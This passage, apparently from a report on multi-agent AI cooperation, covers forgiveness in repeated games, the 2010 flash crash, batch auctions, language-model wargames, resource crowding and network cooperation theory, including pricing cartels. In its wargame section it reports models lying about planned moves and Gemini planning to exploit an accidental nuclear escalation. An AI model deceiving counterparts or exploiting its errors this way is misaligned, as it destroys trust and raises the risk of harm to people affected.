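| Chance of forgiving a defection | Long-run cooperation | Average retaliations after one mistake | Discount factor that deterrence requires |
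|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no end until another mistake | 0.67 |
| 10% | 92% | 9 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 95% | 4 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 97% | 2.3 | 0.95 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first 10%. Agents that meet often can safely forgive more, because frequent meetings raise the discount factor. Faster interaction therefore makes mistaken retaliation happen sooner but also makes it easier to repair, provided that the agents are designed to forgive.

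An agent that knows it defected by mistake can restore cooperation more reliably than chance would. If A accepts one retaliation without answering it, both agents are cooperating again two rounds after the error. This doesn't weaken the threat against deliberate defection, but it works only if A recognises its own error and doesn't take advantage of it.

Some language models may forgive too little. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection. Two agents that responded to each other at the measured rates would end up cooperating at most 42% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the models knew when the games would end, which probably caused some of the defections.

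### The 2010 flash crash

Agents can make each other worse off without retaliating. On 6 May 2010, the price of E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of US shares, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, two US regulators, set out the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes that report at length and examines the trades of individual accounts.

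The trigger was a single large order. At 2:32 p.m., in a nervous market with few buyers, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The order amounted to only about 1.5% of the June contracts traded that day, but it was far more than the usual intermediaries could hold. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts, whose combined net position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, and 179 slower market makers, whose largest position was about half that. The order was roughly 12 times the size of those two positions combined.

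Other traders' reactions caused the amplification. High-frequency traders first bought some of the contracts, then sold them aggressively. They also tended to trade in the direction the price was moving. On the three previous days, they had bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible change) than in a second when it stayed the same, while market makers had bought about 14 fewer. When the price fell, the high-frequency traders therefore tended to push it down further, and the slower market makers bought just before it dropped again.

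The fast traders also passed contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The mutual fund's software set its selling pace by trading volume, so for every 100 contracts the fast traders passed around, it could sell another nine, even though no new buyer had appeared. This is an example of positive feedback, the term used in the title of an economist's 2010 post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

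Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. Their statistical tests found almost no change in how these traders managed their holdings while prices were falling. The same behaviour had done little harm on the previous three days. Testing each trading program under ordinary conditions would therefore not have revealed the danger, which depended on an unusually large order and on how the programs reacted to each other.

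By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, even though investors who had been selling heavily kept selling at first. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. But the low price might have attracted buyers without a pause, and one episode isn't enough to separate the two effects.

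The pause covered only the futures market. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had already spread the fall to shares, and in some shares sell orders still exceeded buy orders after futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the links between trading venues. If AI agents act on several platforms, a circuit breaker on one may likewise leave the others exposed.

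### Auctions instead of races

Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short trading pauses more often at moments of imbalance. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share worth $100.00, and one of them offers to sell at $100.01. Public news then raises the share's value to $100.10. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other nine firms try to buy at the old price. Nine times out of ten, a buy order arrives before the cancellation and the seller has to sell at the old price, even though no firm was faster or better informed. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, calls this sniping.

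Firms recover the loss by widening the spread, $s$, between the prices at which they buy and sell. If investors arrive at rate $\lambda_I$ and news arrives at rate $\lambda_J$ and always moves the value by $J$, the model reduces to

$$\lambda_I\,\frac{s}{2}=\lambda_J\left(J-\frac{s}{2}\right)$$

If nine investors trade for every piece of news, and each piece of news moves the true value by 10 cents, each investor buys 1 cent above the true value or sells 1 cent below it. That money ends up paying for speed. Budish gives the example of a company that spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago to cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

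In a batch auction, the exchange collects all the orders that arrive during an interval and executes them together at one price. A firm with an outdated offer usually has time to withdraw it. If it doesn't, the snipers have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward the new value. A 3-millisecond speed advantage helps only if the news arrives in the last 3 milliseconds of the interval, which happens 3% of the time if auctions run every tenth of a second.

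The main evidence for the diagnosis comes from pairs of assets whose prices should move together, such as E-mini futures and a fund that tracks the same index. The prices do move together over an hour or a minute, but the correlation breaks down over a few milliseconds, and each gap is a chance for a quick profit. According to Budish, competition between ever faster firms from 2005 to 2011 didn't remove these opportunities.

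This supports the claim that continuous trading creates races, but it doesn't show how a market would behave after switching to auctions. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that auctions would attract more standing orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. Auctions might have slowed the rapid passing of contracts in 2010, but they would not have supplied buyers for an order 12 times what intermediaries normally held.

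There are other reasons for caution. The model assumes that all relevant news is public, so it is of little use for understanding traders who lose money because someone else knows more. Even a short delay may be costly for a trader who needs to hedge immediately in another market. Exchanges that charge for fast connections profit from the race and may not want to end it.

Batching could even help AI sellers collude in a small market, because it makes all their updates simultaneous. In experiments by Conjeaud and colleagues, learning algorithms without memory colluded only when their updates tended to coincide. This is less of a concern in a futures market with thousands of accounts.

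### Simulated crises

Agents that represent rival states would react directly to each other, whereas financial traders in a crash mostly react to prices. An essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives a hypothetical example. An agent built to break into networks might learn that bolder attacks get further, while an agent built to defend them might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Each would then give the other a reason to escalate. Researchers have also tested language models in invented military crises.

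In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented countries while another model generated the consequences of their decisions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed significant initial escalation. They still chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear action was rare. A 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results.

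Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intended moves, and could lie. Payne scored the options on a scale where 125 marks nuclear threats and signals, 450 the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, 850 the threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not the scores.

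At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts the figure at about 75%, which is close to the average rate for an individual player. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

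The game's rules partly explain the absence of concessions, which Payne finds puzzling. Territory moved toward whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. Because the game was zero-sum, no peaceful bargain could leave both players better off. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but a player could still win after using them. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, so these rates are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a dispute where both sides gain from peace.

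The choice of model also mattered a great deal. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without either going above 125. Long interactions could therefore involve either rapid escalation or lasting restraint.

The games also included the kind of mistake that traps tit-for-tat players in retaliation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one. The player responsible knew the change was accidental, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2.

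A player could have used its public statement to explain an accident or held back in the next round, but in some of Payne's examples the models planned to exploit the accident instead. Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its territorial gains. An agent can repair the damage from its own error by accepting one retaliation, but this would fail if the agent exploited the error instead. An opponent that sometimes lies about its plans is also hard to believe when it says that an action was an accident.

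The way a crisis is described also affects how much AI models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute and concluded that nobody knows where the escalation comes from.

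### What a deadline changes

Nine of Payne's games had no stated deadline, though they stopped after 40 turns at most. In the other 12, the scenario set a time limit.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2, median highest escalation | 175 | 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, median highest escalation | about 850 | about 850 |
| GPT-5.2, wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
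| Claude Sonnet 4, wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting both sides of the game it played against its own copy. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on what turned out to be the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of acting less aggressively than it threatened.

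The retaliation condition would predict this near a known end, when few or no rounds remain in which to punish an attacker. A losing player has even less reason to hold back. But half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early, so last-minute attacks can't explain all of the difference.

A more serious weakness of the comparison, which Payne acknowledges, is that no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. The games without a deadline concerned a shift in power between states or the defence of an ally. Those with one concerned a contested resource, a military standoff, the survival of a regime or fear of a first strike. Fear of a first strike, for example, could push a model to attack even without a deadline.

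The resource scenario is the most useful comparison because it poses the least obvious threat to a state's survival. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 to 725 there, compared with 125 to 450 in games without a deadline, so a real deadline effect is plausible. But the sample is small, and according to Live Science the study has not been peer reviewed.

A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a stated end. The design in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) would suit this. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, any attack ends the game, and the agents don't know how many periods remain. Researchers could tell half of the pairs which period is last and keep everything else the same.

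Simpler games suggest that models respond to how much time remains but may not reason far with that information. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that 99% of Gemini's explanations for its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma mentioned the time horizon when the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round. When the chance was 10%, 65% of them did. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't cut back as a known last round approached. Smaller models behaved the same way whether or not the end was fixed. The larger model seems to have associated a fixed end with less cooperation from the start, without working backward from the final round.

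A hard deadline may therefore change a negotiating agent's behaviour long before time runs out. Good behaviour in tests without a deadline is weak evidence of how the agent will behave under one.

### More agents and less to share

Crowding is another source of conflict. When more agents compete for the same resource, they may harm each other without interacting directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites. The combined volume of their requests took some of the sites down, although nobody had meant to attack them.

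Two experiments from 2017 shaped research on this problem. In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two reinforcement learners collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. Pérolat and colleagues studied a larger group in a field where apples grew back faster when other apples remained nearby. The learners first stripped the field. Later they learned to knock each other out. This conflict relieved the crowding by leaving fewer of them harvesting at any time, which let the apples recover, but it also left the harvest unequally divided.

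Experiments with language-model agents find similar overuse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a 2024 test in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. The newer study compares abundance with scarcity in a shared energy system. It also calculates what a single planner could sustain, which makes it possible to distinguish overuse by the group from shortages that even a perfect planner couldn't have avoided.

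In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the scarcity of a resource while keeping the number of agents fixed at seven. The agents repeatedly decided whether to request the resource, which could serve between one and six of them, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. Making the agents more capable could leave the group worse off. The agents ran on GPT-2 and other models with at most 410 million parameters, so they are closer to software on a small device than to current commercial agents.

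*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents shared limited capacity no better than simple baseline rules. One likely reason is that similar agents make the same choice at the same time. If seven agents each requested access independently with probability 3/7, demand would exceed a capacity of three in about 35% of rounds. Seven agents that always made the same choice would either overload the resource or leave it idle in every round. Randomness, or a mix of models, can therefore reduce crowding even if no agent becomes more cooperative.

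The effects of population size are harder to establish. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) capped its population at 60 and found that GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked less when they shared more. These results compare models under a single cap, so they don't show how adding agents changes behavior.

*Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) varied the number of agents from 2,000 to 8,000 on a grid of fixed size with a rich and a poor region. The agents followed simple rules and didn't use language models. When one region had twice the resources of the other, every agent chose the high-effort, competitive strategy, however crowded the grid was. But crowding pushed some agents into the poorer region, which spread the population more evenly.

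### Separating crowding from speed

Adding agents to a shared service usually changes several things at once. Suppose ten agents share an interface that accepts 600 requests an hour, and each agent decides once a minute how many requests to send. The table shows four ways to change this arrangement.

| Change | Agents | Requests available per agent per hour | Decisions per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
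| Starting point | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Double the agents | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Double the agents and the limit | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Halve the limit | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Double the speed of decisions | 10 | 60 | 120 |

Doubling only the number of agents makes the group larger and resources scarcer at the same time. The third row isolates group size, the fourth isolates scarcity and the fifth isolates speed. Johnson's experiment resembles the fourth row. Damage to a service depends only on the total number of requests, so 20 crawlers each sending one request a second do the same damage as one crawler sending 20. But the number of crawlers makes a large difference to cooperation, because a single crawler bears all the harm of crashing a site it needs.

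Larger groups weaken restraint even when there is plenty for everyone. Suppose each unit left in a shared stock doubles by the next day, and $N$ agents then divide the stock equally. An agent that leaves one unit gets back $2/N$ units. It breaks even with one partner but gets back only 0.2 units with nine partners, although the group would still double its return by waiting.

Speed can make this worse. If agents can harvest every hour, a unit left behind grows by only about 3% before someone else can take it. An agent sharing with one partner then gets back about 0.51 units at the next harvest for each unit it leaves, compared with 1 when harvests are daily. But hourly harvests also let the other agents respond to overuse within an hour. Faster access should therefore do the most harm among agents that don't monitor or punish each other, and it may help those that do. An operator can avoid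 depending on monitoring or punishment by giving each agent a daily quota, because agents then have a reason to leave units to grow that nobody else may take.

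## How fixed networks affect cooperation in theory

Retaliation can sustain cooperation among agents that remember what a partner did and care about later rounds. A fixed network can sustain cooperation among much simpler agents, which never look ahead and just copy neighbours that are doing well, because it lets cooperators interact mostly with each other. Biologists developed much of this theory to explain cooperation in nature, so its relevance to AI agents depends on how closely they resemble these simple agents.

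### Clusters of cooperators

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid. Each player, either a cooperator or a defector, played all its neighbours, added up its payoffs and then adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, itself included. Groups of cooperators survived on the grid, whereas defectors would always score higher and take over if everyone met everyone.

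For example, if each player has eight neighbours and the payoffs are those in the earlier table (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 1 each for mutual defection), a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors lasts indefinitely. The cooperator in the middle has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 24. The highest-earning defectors touch three cooperators and earn 20. Everyone else in the block is next to the middle player, so they copy it and keep cooperating. The defectors aren't next to it, so they keep defecting.

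A two-by-two block of cooperators disappears at once, because its members earn 9 each while some of the neighbouring defectors earn 16. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 40, so all its neighbours copy it. Cooperators can therefore survive alongside defectors but cannot prevent them from invading.

### The benefit-to-cost rule

Later work mostly uses the donation game. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up an amount $c$ and the neighbour gains a larger amount $b$. A defector gives nothing. For example, if an agent spends one minute of computing time checking a neighbour's work and saves that neighbour five minutes, $b/c$ is 5.

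*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studied this game on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, $k$. At each step, one random player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy neighbours that earn more. Biologists call this death-birth updating, because in their version a player dies and a neighbour's offspring takes its place.

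Copying makes neighbours alike. If $q_{C|C}$ is the share of a cooperator's neighbours that cooperate, and $q_{C|D}$ is the same share for a defector, then under this rule

$$q_{C|C}-q_{C|D}=\frac{1}{k-1}$$

So among $k-1$ neighbours, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector has.

Now suppose a player is choosing between a cooperating neighbour and a defecting one. Its own past behaviour benefited both equally, so only their other $k-1$ neighbours can make a difference. The cooperator has one extra cooperator among them, which is worth $b$, but it pays $c$ for each of its $k$ neighbours. It earns more than the defector if $b>kc$, or

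$$\frac{b}{c}>k$$

If each agent has four neighbours, the benefit would therefore have to be more than four times the cost. Checking a neighbour's work, in the example above, would just meet this condition.

The derivation assumes that the network is much larger than $k$ and has no loops, so a player's neighbours aren't linked to each other. It also assumes weak selection, in which payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom. Selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator among $N-1$ defectors has a greater than $1/N$ chance of taking over the population, where $1/N$ is its chance if payoffs had no effect on copying. This is a low threshold, and the rule doesn't predict that most agents will cooperate.

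### Who competes with whom

The result depends heavily on how players copy each other. The table combines results from Ohtsuki and colleagues with one from *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006), which shows that pairwise comparison is equivalent to birth-death updating in its model.

| How strategies spread | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random player copies a neighbour, preferring those that earn more (death-birth) | $b/c>k$ |
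| A random player does the same but may also keep its own strategy, especially if it earns a lot (imitation) | $b/c>k+2$ |
| A random player compares itself with one neighbour and is more likely to copy it if it earns more (pairwise comparison) | never |
| Players that earn more are more likely to pass their strategy to a random neighbour (birth-death) | never |

Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes directly with a defector next to it. The cooperator gains $b$ from having one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector gains $b$ from the cooperator itself. These gains cancel, leaving the cooperator with the cost, $kc$. Under death-birth updating, the two competitors are both neighbours of a third player. They may not be linked to each other, in which case the cooperator doesn't help its rival.

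An agent that copies its most successful neighbour comes close to death-birth updating, whereas one that copies a neighbour only if that neighbour is doing better than itself is making a pairwise comparison. When selection is weak and all agents have the same number of neighbours, only the first of the two rules can favour cooperation, even though the difference between them can look trivial in software.

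### Why density works against cooperation

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, drop the assumption of a very large network. If $N$ players have $k$ neighbours each, death-birth updating favours cooperation when

$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{N-2}{N/k-2}$$

provided that $N/k$ is greater than 2.

| Neighbours per agent | Density with 50 agents | Threshold with 50 agents | Threshold with 500 agents |
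|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 16 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 96 | 21.7 |
| 25 | 0.51 | never favoured | 27.7 |
| 49 | 1.00 | never favoured | 61 |

In a sparse network, a cooperator mostly helps agents that aren't competing with it to be copied. As the network becomes denser, the cooperator increasingly helps its competitors too. Once each agent is linked to half the population, such as 25 neighbours in a population of 50, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Having 25 neighbours is much less of an obstacle in a population of 500, so calculating the threshold requires the number of agents as well as the degree or density.

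Above that point the formula gives a negative threshold, and selection can favour spite, where an agent harms its neighbours at a loss to itself. If all 50 agents are linked to each other, the threshold is −49, so spite spreads if each neighbour loses more than 49 times what the agent loses. Among imitators, a dense network can therefore favour conflict as well as prevent cooperation.

Small teams are especially unfavourable to cooperation. Allen and colleagues list all six connected networks of four players with equally weighted links, and cooperation can be favoured on only one of them, the line. With six players, it can be favoured on 43 of the 112 such networks.

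The formula does not include clustering, the share of an agent's neighbours that are linked to each other. So ten teams of five that rarely interact with each other have the same threshold, 4.6, as a random network of 50 agents with four neighbours each. Clusters of cooperators matter in this theory, but they can form even when an agent's neighbours are not linked to each other.

Selection may have only a small effect even when $b/c$ is well above the threshold. Suppose 50 agents are arranged in a ring, $b/c$ is 6, and cooperating reduces an agent's chance of being copied by about 1%. Under Allen and colleagues' approximation, a lone cooperator takes over roughly 3% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

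### Frequent contact with a few partners

Allen and colleagues also let links have different weights, which set how often two players interact and how likely they are to copy each other. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling every interaction frequency does not change the result. In the retaliation model, by contrast, more frequent interaction raises the discount factor.

Interacting more often with some partners than others helps cooperation. Suppose 50 agents are all linked to one another, but each has one regular partner with a heavier link. Cooperation becomes possible when that link has more than about nine times the weight of each of the others. The benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed about 17 when the link has 20 times the weight, and about 4.3 when it has 50 times. At 20 times, the network behaves as if each agent had about ten neighbours instead of 49. *Evolutionary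 games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) calls a measure of this kind the effective degree.

Timing can also reduce the effective number of neighbours. In the simulations in *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, agents with four neighbours could be active in different time slots, and cooperators often took over when $b/c$ was 4 or less. This does not necessarily break the rule, because agents in different slots never meet. If an agent's four neighbours were spread evenly over two slots, it would have only two at a time. An operator that runs agents in shifts could therefore make a network effectively sparser without removing any links.

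### Hubs and irregular networks

Real networks rarely give every agent the same degree. For any network with death-birth updating, Allen and colleagues find the threshold

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^*=\frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}$$

Two players at the ends of a random walk of $n$ steps can each trace their strategy back through the players it was copied from, and $t_n$ is the average time until the two histories meet. The shorter this time, the more likely the players are to have the same strategy. Under the formula, a cooperator has to earn more, on average, than players two steps away, because it competes with them to be copied. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to games that change as agents play.

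A star, where one hub is linked to every other player, cannot favour cooperation under this formula. The players at the edge compete with each other and all receive the same benefit from the hub, so an edge player that cooperates only lowers its own payoff. But if a link joins the hubs of two large stars, the threshold drops to 2.5. The interaction network of the five kettle sellers has a threshold of about −22, so, like the single star, it cannot favour cooperation.

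Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for cooperation on 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and it became harder as the average degree rose. But networks with the same average degree often had very different thresholds, so average degree only roughly predicts the threshold.

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco got a much more favourable result for hubs in 2005. They simulated scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a few players, the hubs, have very many. According to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, cooperation dominated throughout the range of payoffs they studied, in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game.

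Hubs can help cooperation because being copied by neighbours raises a cooperating hub's payoff but lowers a defecting hub's. Suppose $b$ is 3, $c$ is 1, and a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, half of which cooperate. The hub receives 75 and gives up 50, for a net payoff of 25, while a defector with two links, both to cooperators, gets only 6. If the hub's neighbours all copy it because its payoff is higher, that payoff rises to 100. A defecting hub would start with 75 but get nothing once its neighbours all copied it.

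This works because players add up their payoffs over all their links. If they took averages instead, the cooperating hub would earn 0.5 per link and the defector 3, so the defector would look more successful. For the two joined stars, Allen and colleagues' formula for added payoffs lowers the threshold from 2.5 toward 1 as the stars grow, so almost any cooperation with a net benefit would be favoured. A single star still can't favour cooperation, because its hub has no other hub to compete with.

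Among AI agents, how much influence hubs have may depend on how an operator ranks the agents. Hubs have the influence they do in Santos and Pacheco's model if the operator ranks agents by total profit or total tasks completed, but not if it ranks them by profit per interaction.

Santos and Pacheco's result also requires payoffs to have a strong effect on copying. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* contrasts this strong selection with the weak selection assumed by the $b/c>k$ rule. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, players compared themselves with one random neighbour, a method that never favours cooperation when selection is weak and every player has the same number of neighbours. The reply to their study found that results on scale-free networks depended strongly on how strategies spread, which weakens any general claim that hubs promote cooperation.

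### When structure reduces cooperation

How a fixed network affects cooperation also depends on the game. Suppose two agents share a service that has broken down. A working service is worth 3 to each, and the repair costs 2, which they split if both help. Each earns 2 if both help and nothing if neither does. If only one helps, the helper earns 1 and the other earns 3. This is called a snowdrift game, after the example of two drivers who must clear a snowdrift blocking their road. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by cooperating if the other won't.

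With these payoffs, a large population in which anyone can meet anyone settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that placing the players on a grid often reduced the share of cooperators, and eliminated them when cooperating meant giving up enough relative to the benefit. Copying makes neighbours alike, although a player in this game does best by doing the opposite of what a neighbour does.

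Theorists use the snowdrift game, also known as hawk-dove or chicken, to model disputes in which someone has to back down. A network that reduces cooperation in this game could therefore increase conflict.

But the condition that Allen and colleagues derive for other two-player games, assuming death-birth updating and weak selection, gives the opposite result. With the payoffs above, neither strategy has an advantage in a large mixed population, and any network with a positive donation-game threshold favors cooperation. Structure can therefore help or harm cooperation in the same game, depending on how agents learn from each other and how strongly payoffs influence them.

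### A test with people

Early experiments with people gave the theory little support. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed groups of 24 people on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network, and found that network structure had no significant effect on average contributions. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed an experiment with 400 people on grids and noted that recent experiments had found substantially less cooperation than the models predicted.

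Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, attribute most of these results to players having too many neighbours for the benefit on offer. They calculate that Suri and Watts used an effective $b/c$ of 2.67 with five neighbours, so the rule would have predicted cooperation to fail.

Experiments tested the rule by arranging people in rings. Each person either did nothing or paid 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour a fixed benefit. After each round, people saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In the first experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio ($b/c$) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed, but declined when the experimenters reshuffled everyone's position each round.

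In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played games of 15 rounds, with $b/c$ and $k$ each set to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game when $b/c$ exceeded $k$, and kept falling when it didn't. Cooperators clustered together only in the first case, which was also the only one where defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling players' positions made cooperation decline, as in the first experiment. The groups averaged 24 people, and the finite formula sorts the nine conditions the same way as the simple rule.

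The experiments support the prediction better than the explanation behind it, because people in a ring could also retaliate against defectors. Retaliating well is harder with more neighbours, because each person had to make the same choice toward all of them, so punishing one defector also hurt the cooperators nearby. Rand and colleagues reply that fixed partners hadn't sustained cooperation in the earlier experiments, so repetition alone isn't enough. They also suggest a simpler reason why the rule might work, which is that a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to break even when $b/c$ is greater than $k$.

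Two earlier experiments satisfied the rule without producing stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that one ran each network only once, and that in the other, participants weren't told the payoffs. People who don't understand a game may experiment more, and random switching breaks up clusters of cooperators. In the second ring experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when $b/c$ exceeded $k$. With that much switching, the theoretical threshold for $b/c$ rises from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four.

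### Agents that don't copy their neighbours

In a one-round donation game, an agent that reasons about its choice and cares only about its own payoff will defect on any network. Being in a cluster doesn't change this, because clusters help cooperators only if other agents copy successful agents. In repeated play, the agent might cooperate to avoid retaliation, but then the earlier theory of patience and monitoring applies.

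Memory can also make degree matter less. In the models above, a player treats all its neighbours alike. An agent that remembers individuals can stop helping one defector and keep helping the rest, so each link becomes a separate repeated game. Under grim trigger, a defector saves $c$ once and then loses $b-c$ in every later round, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least $c/b$. If $b/c$ is 3, that threshold is 0.33 whether an agent has two neighbours or 20. Imitators with 20 neighbours would need a benefit more than 20 times the cost. Degree still matters to agents with memory if extra neighbours reduce how often they meet each one.

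Sellers may also not know whom to copy, because they can usually see each other's prices but not each other's profits. An agent whose output varies at random will sometimes defect, which would raise the threshold as it did for people.

Central updating is probably the biggest departure from the theory. An operator may compare all its agents and copy the best performer's prompt to the others, regardless of how they are linked. Allen and colleagues extend their model to cases where agents interact on one network and copy on another. If any agent can copy any other, the formula gives a threshold of $-(N-1)$ regardless of who interacts with whom, so local interaction doesn't protect cooperators.

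But an operator can avoid this by testing each policy on a whole group, with every agent using it, and keeping the policy with the best average result. Cooperators then earn $b-c$ per link and defectors earn nothing, so cooperation wins on any network. The choice of what to measure can therefore matter more than the network's structure.

The theory fits best where agents, or the people running them, copy prompts, code or pricing rules from successful neighbours they can observe. Language-model agents that make a fresh decision each round need separate testing.

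### When the cooperators are a cartel

For sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high. The cost to a seller is the profit it could have made by undercutting its rivals, and the benefit goes to those rivals. The theory's payoffs again leave out customers, so it applies unchanged to a cartel.

Suppose each link is a separate local market with two sellers, and each seller charges one price in all its markets. Pricing isn't exactly a donation game, but Rand and colleagues give a general version of the rule, which replaces $b/c$ with

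$$\frac{T+R-S-P}{T+P-R-S}$$

Here $R$ is each seller's profit if both charge the monopoly price, and $P$ is each seller's profit if both charge the competitive price. If only one charges the competitive price, it earns $T$ and the other earns $S$. In the standard pricing market, $R = 0.337$, $P = 0.223$, $T = 0.368$ and $S = 0.118$, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. Among sellers that copy successful neighbours by death-birth updating, selection would therefore favour the monopoly price over the competitive price if each seller had two rivals, but not if it had three or more.

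Dividing a market into many small local ones could thus protect a cartel of imitators, and giving each seller more rivals could undermine it. In theory, imitation never favours the high price in a market where three or more sellers all compete with each other. Patient sellers that retaliate could still sustain a high price in such a market, even in large groups if they meet often enough. Persistent high prices in a fully connected market are therefore evidence against simple imitation as the cause.

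Adding links to break up a cartel is risky because spite can succeed in dense networks of agents that imitate each other. Customers would gain if sellers harmed each other by cutting prices, but not if they flooded rivals' sites with requests.

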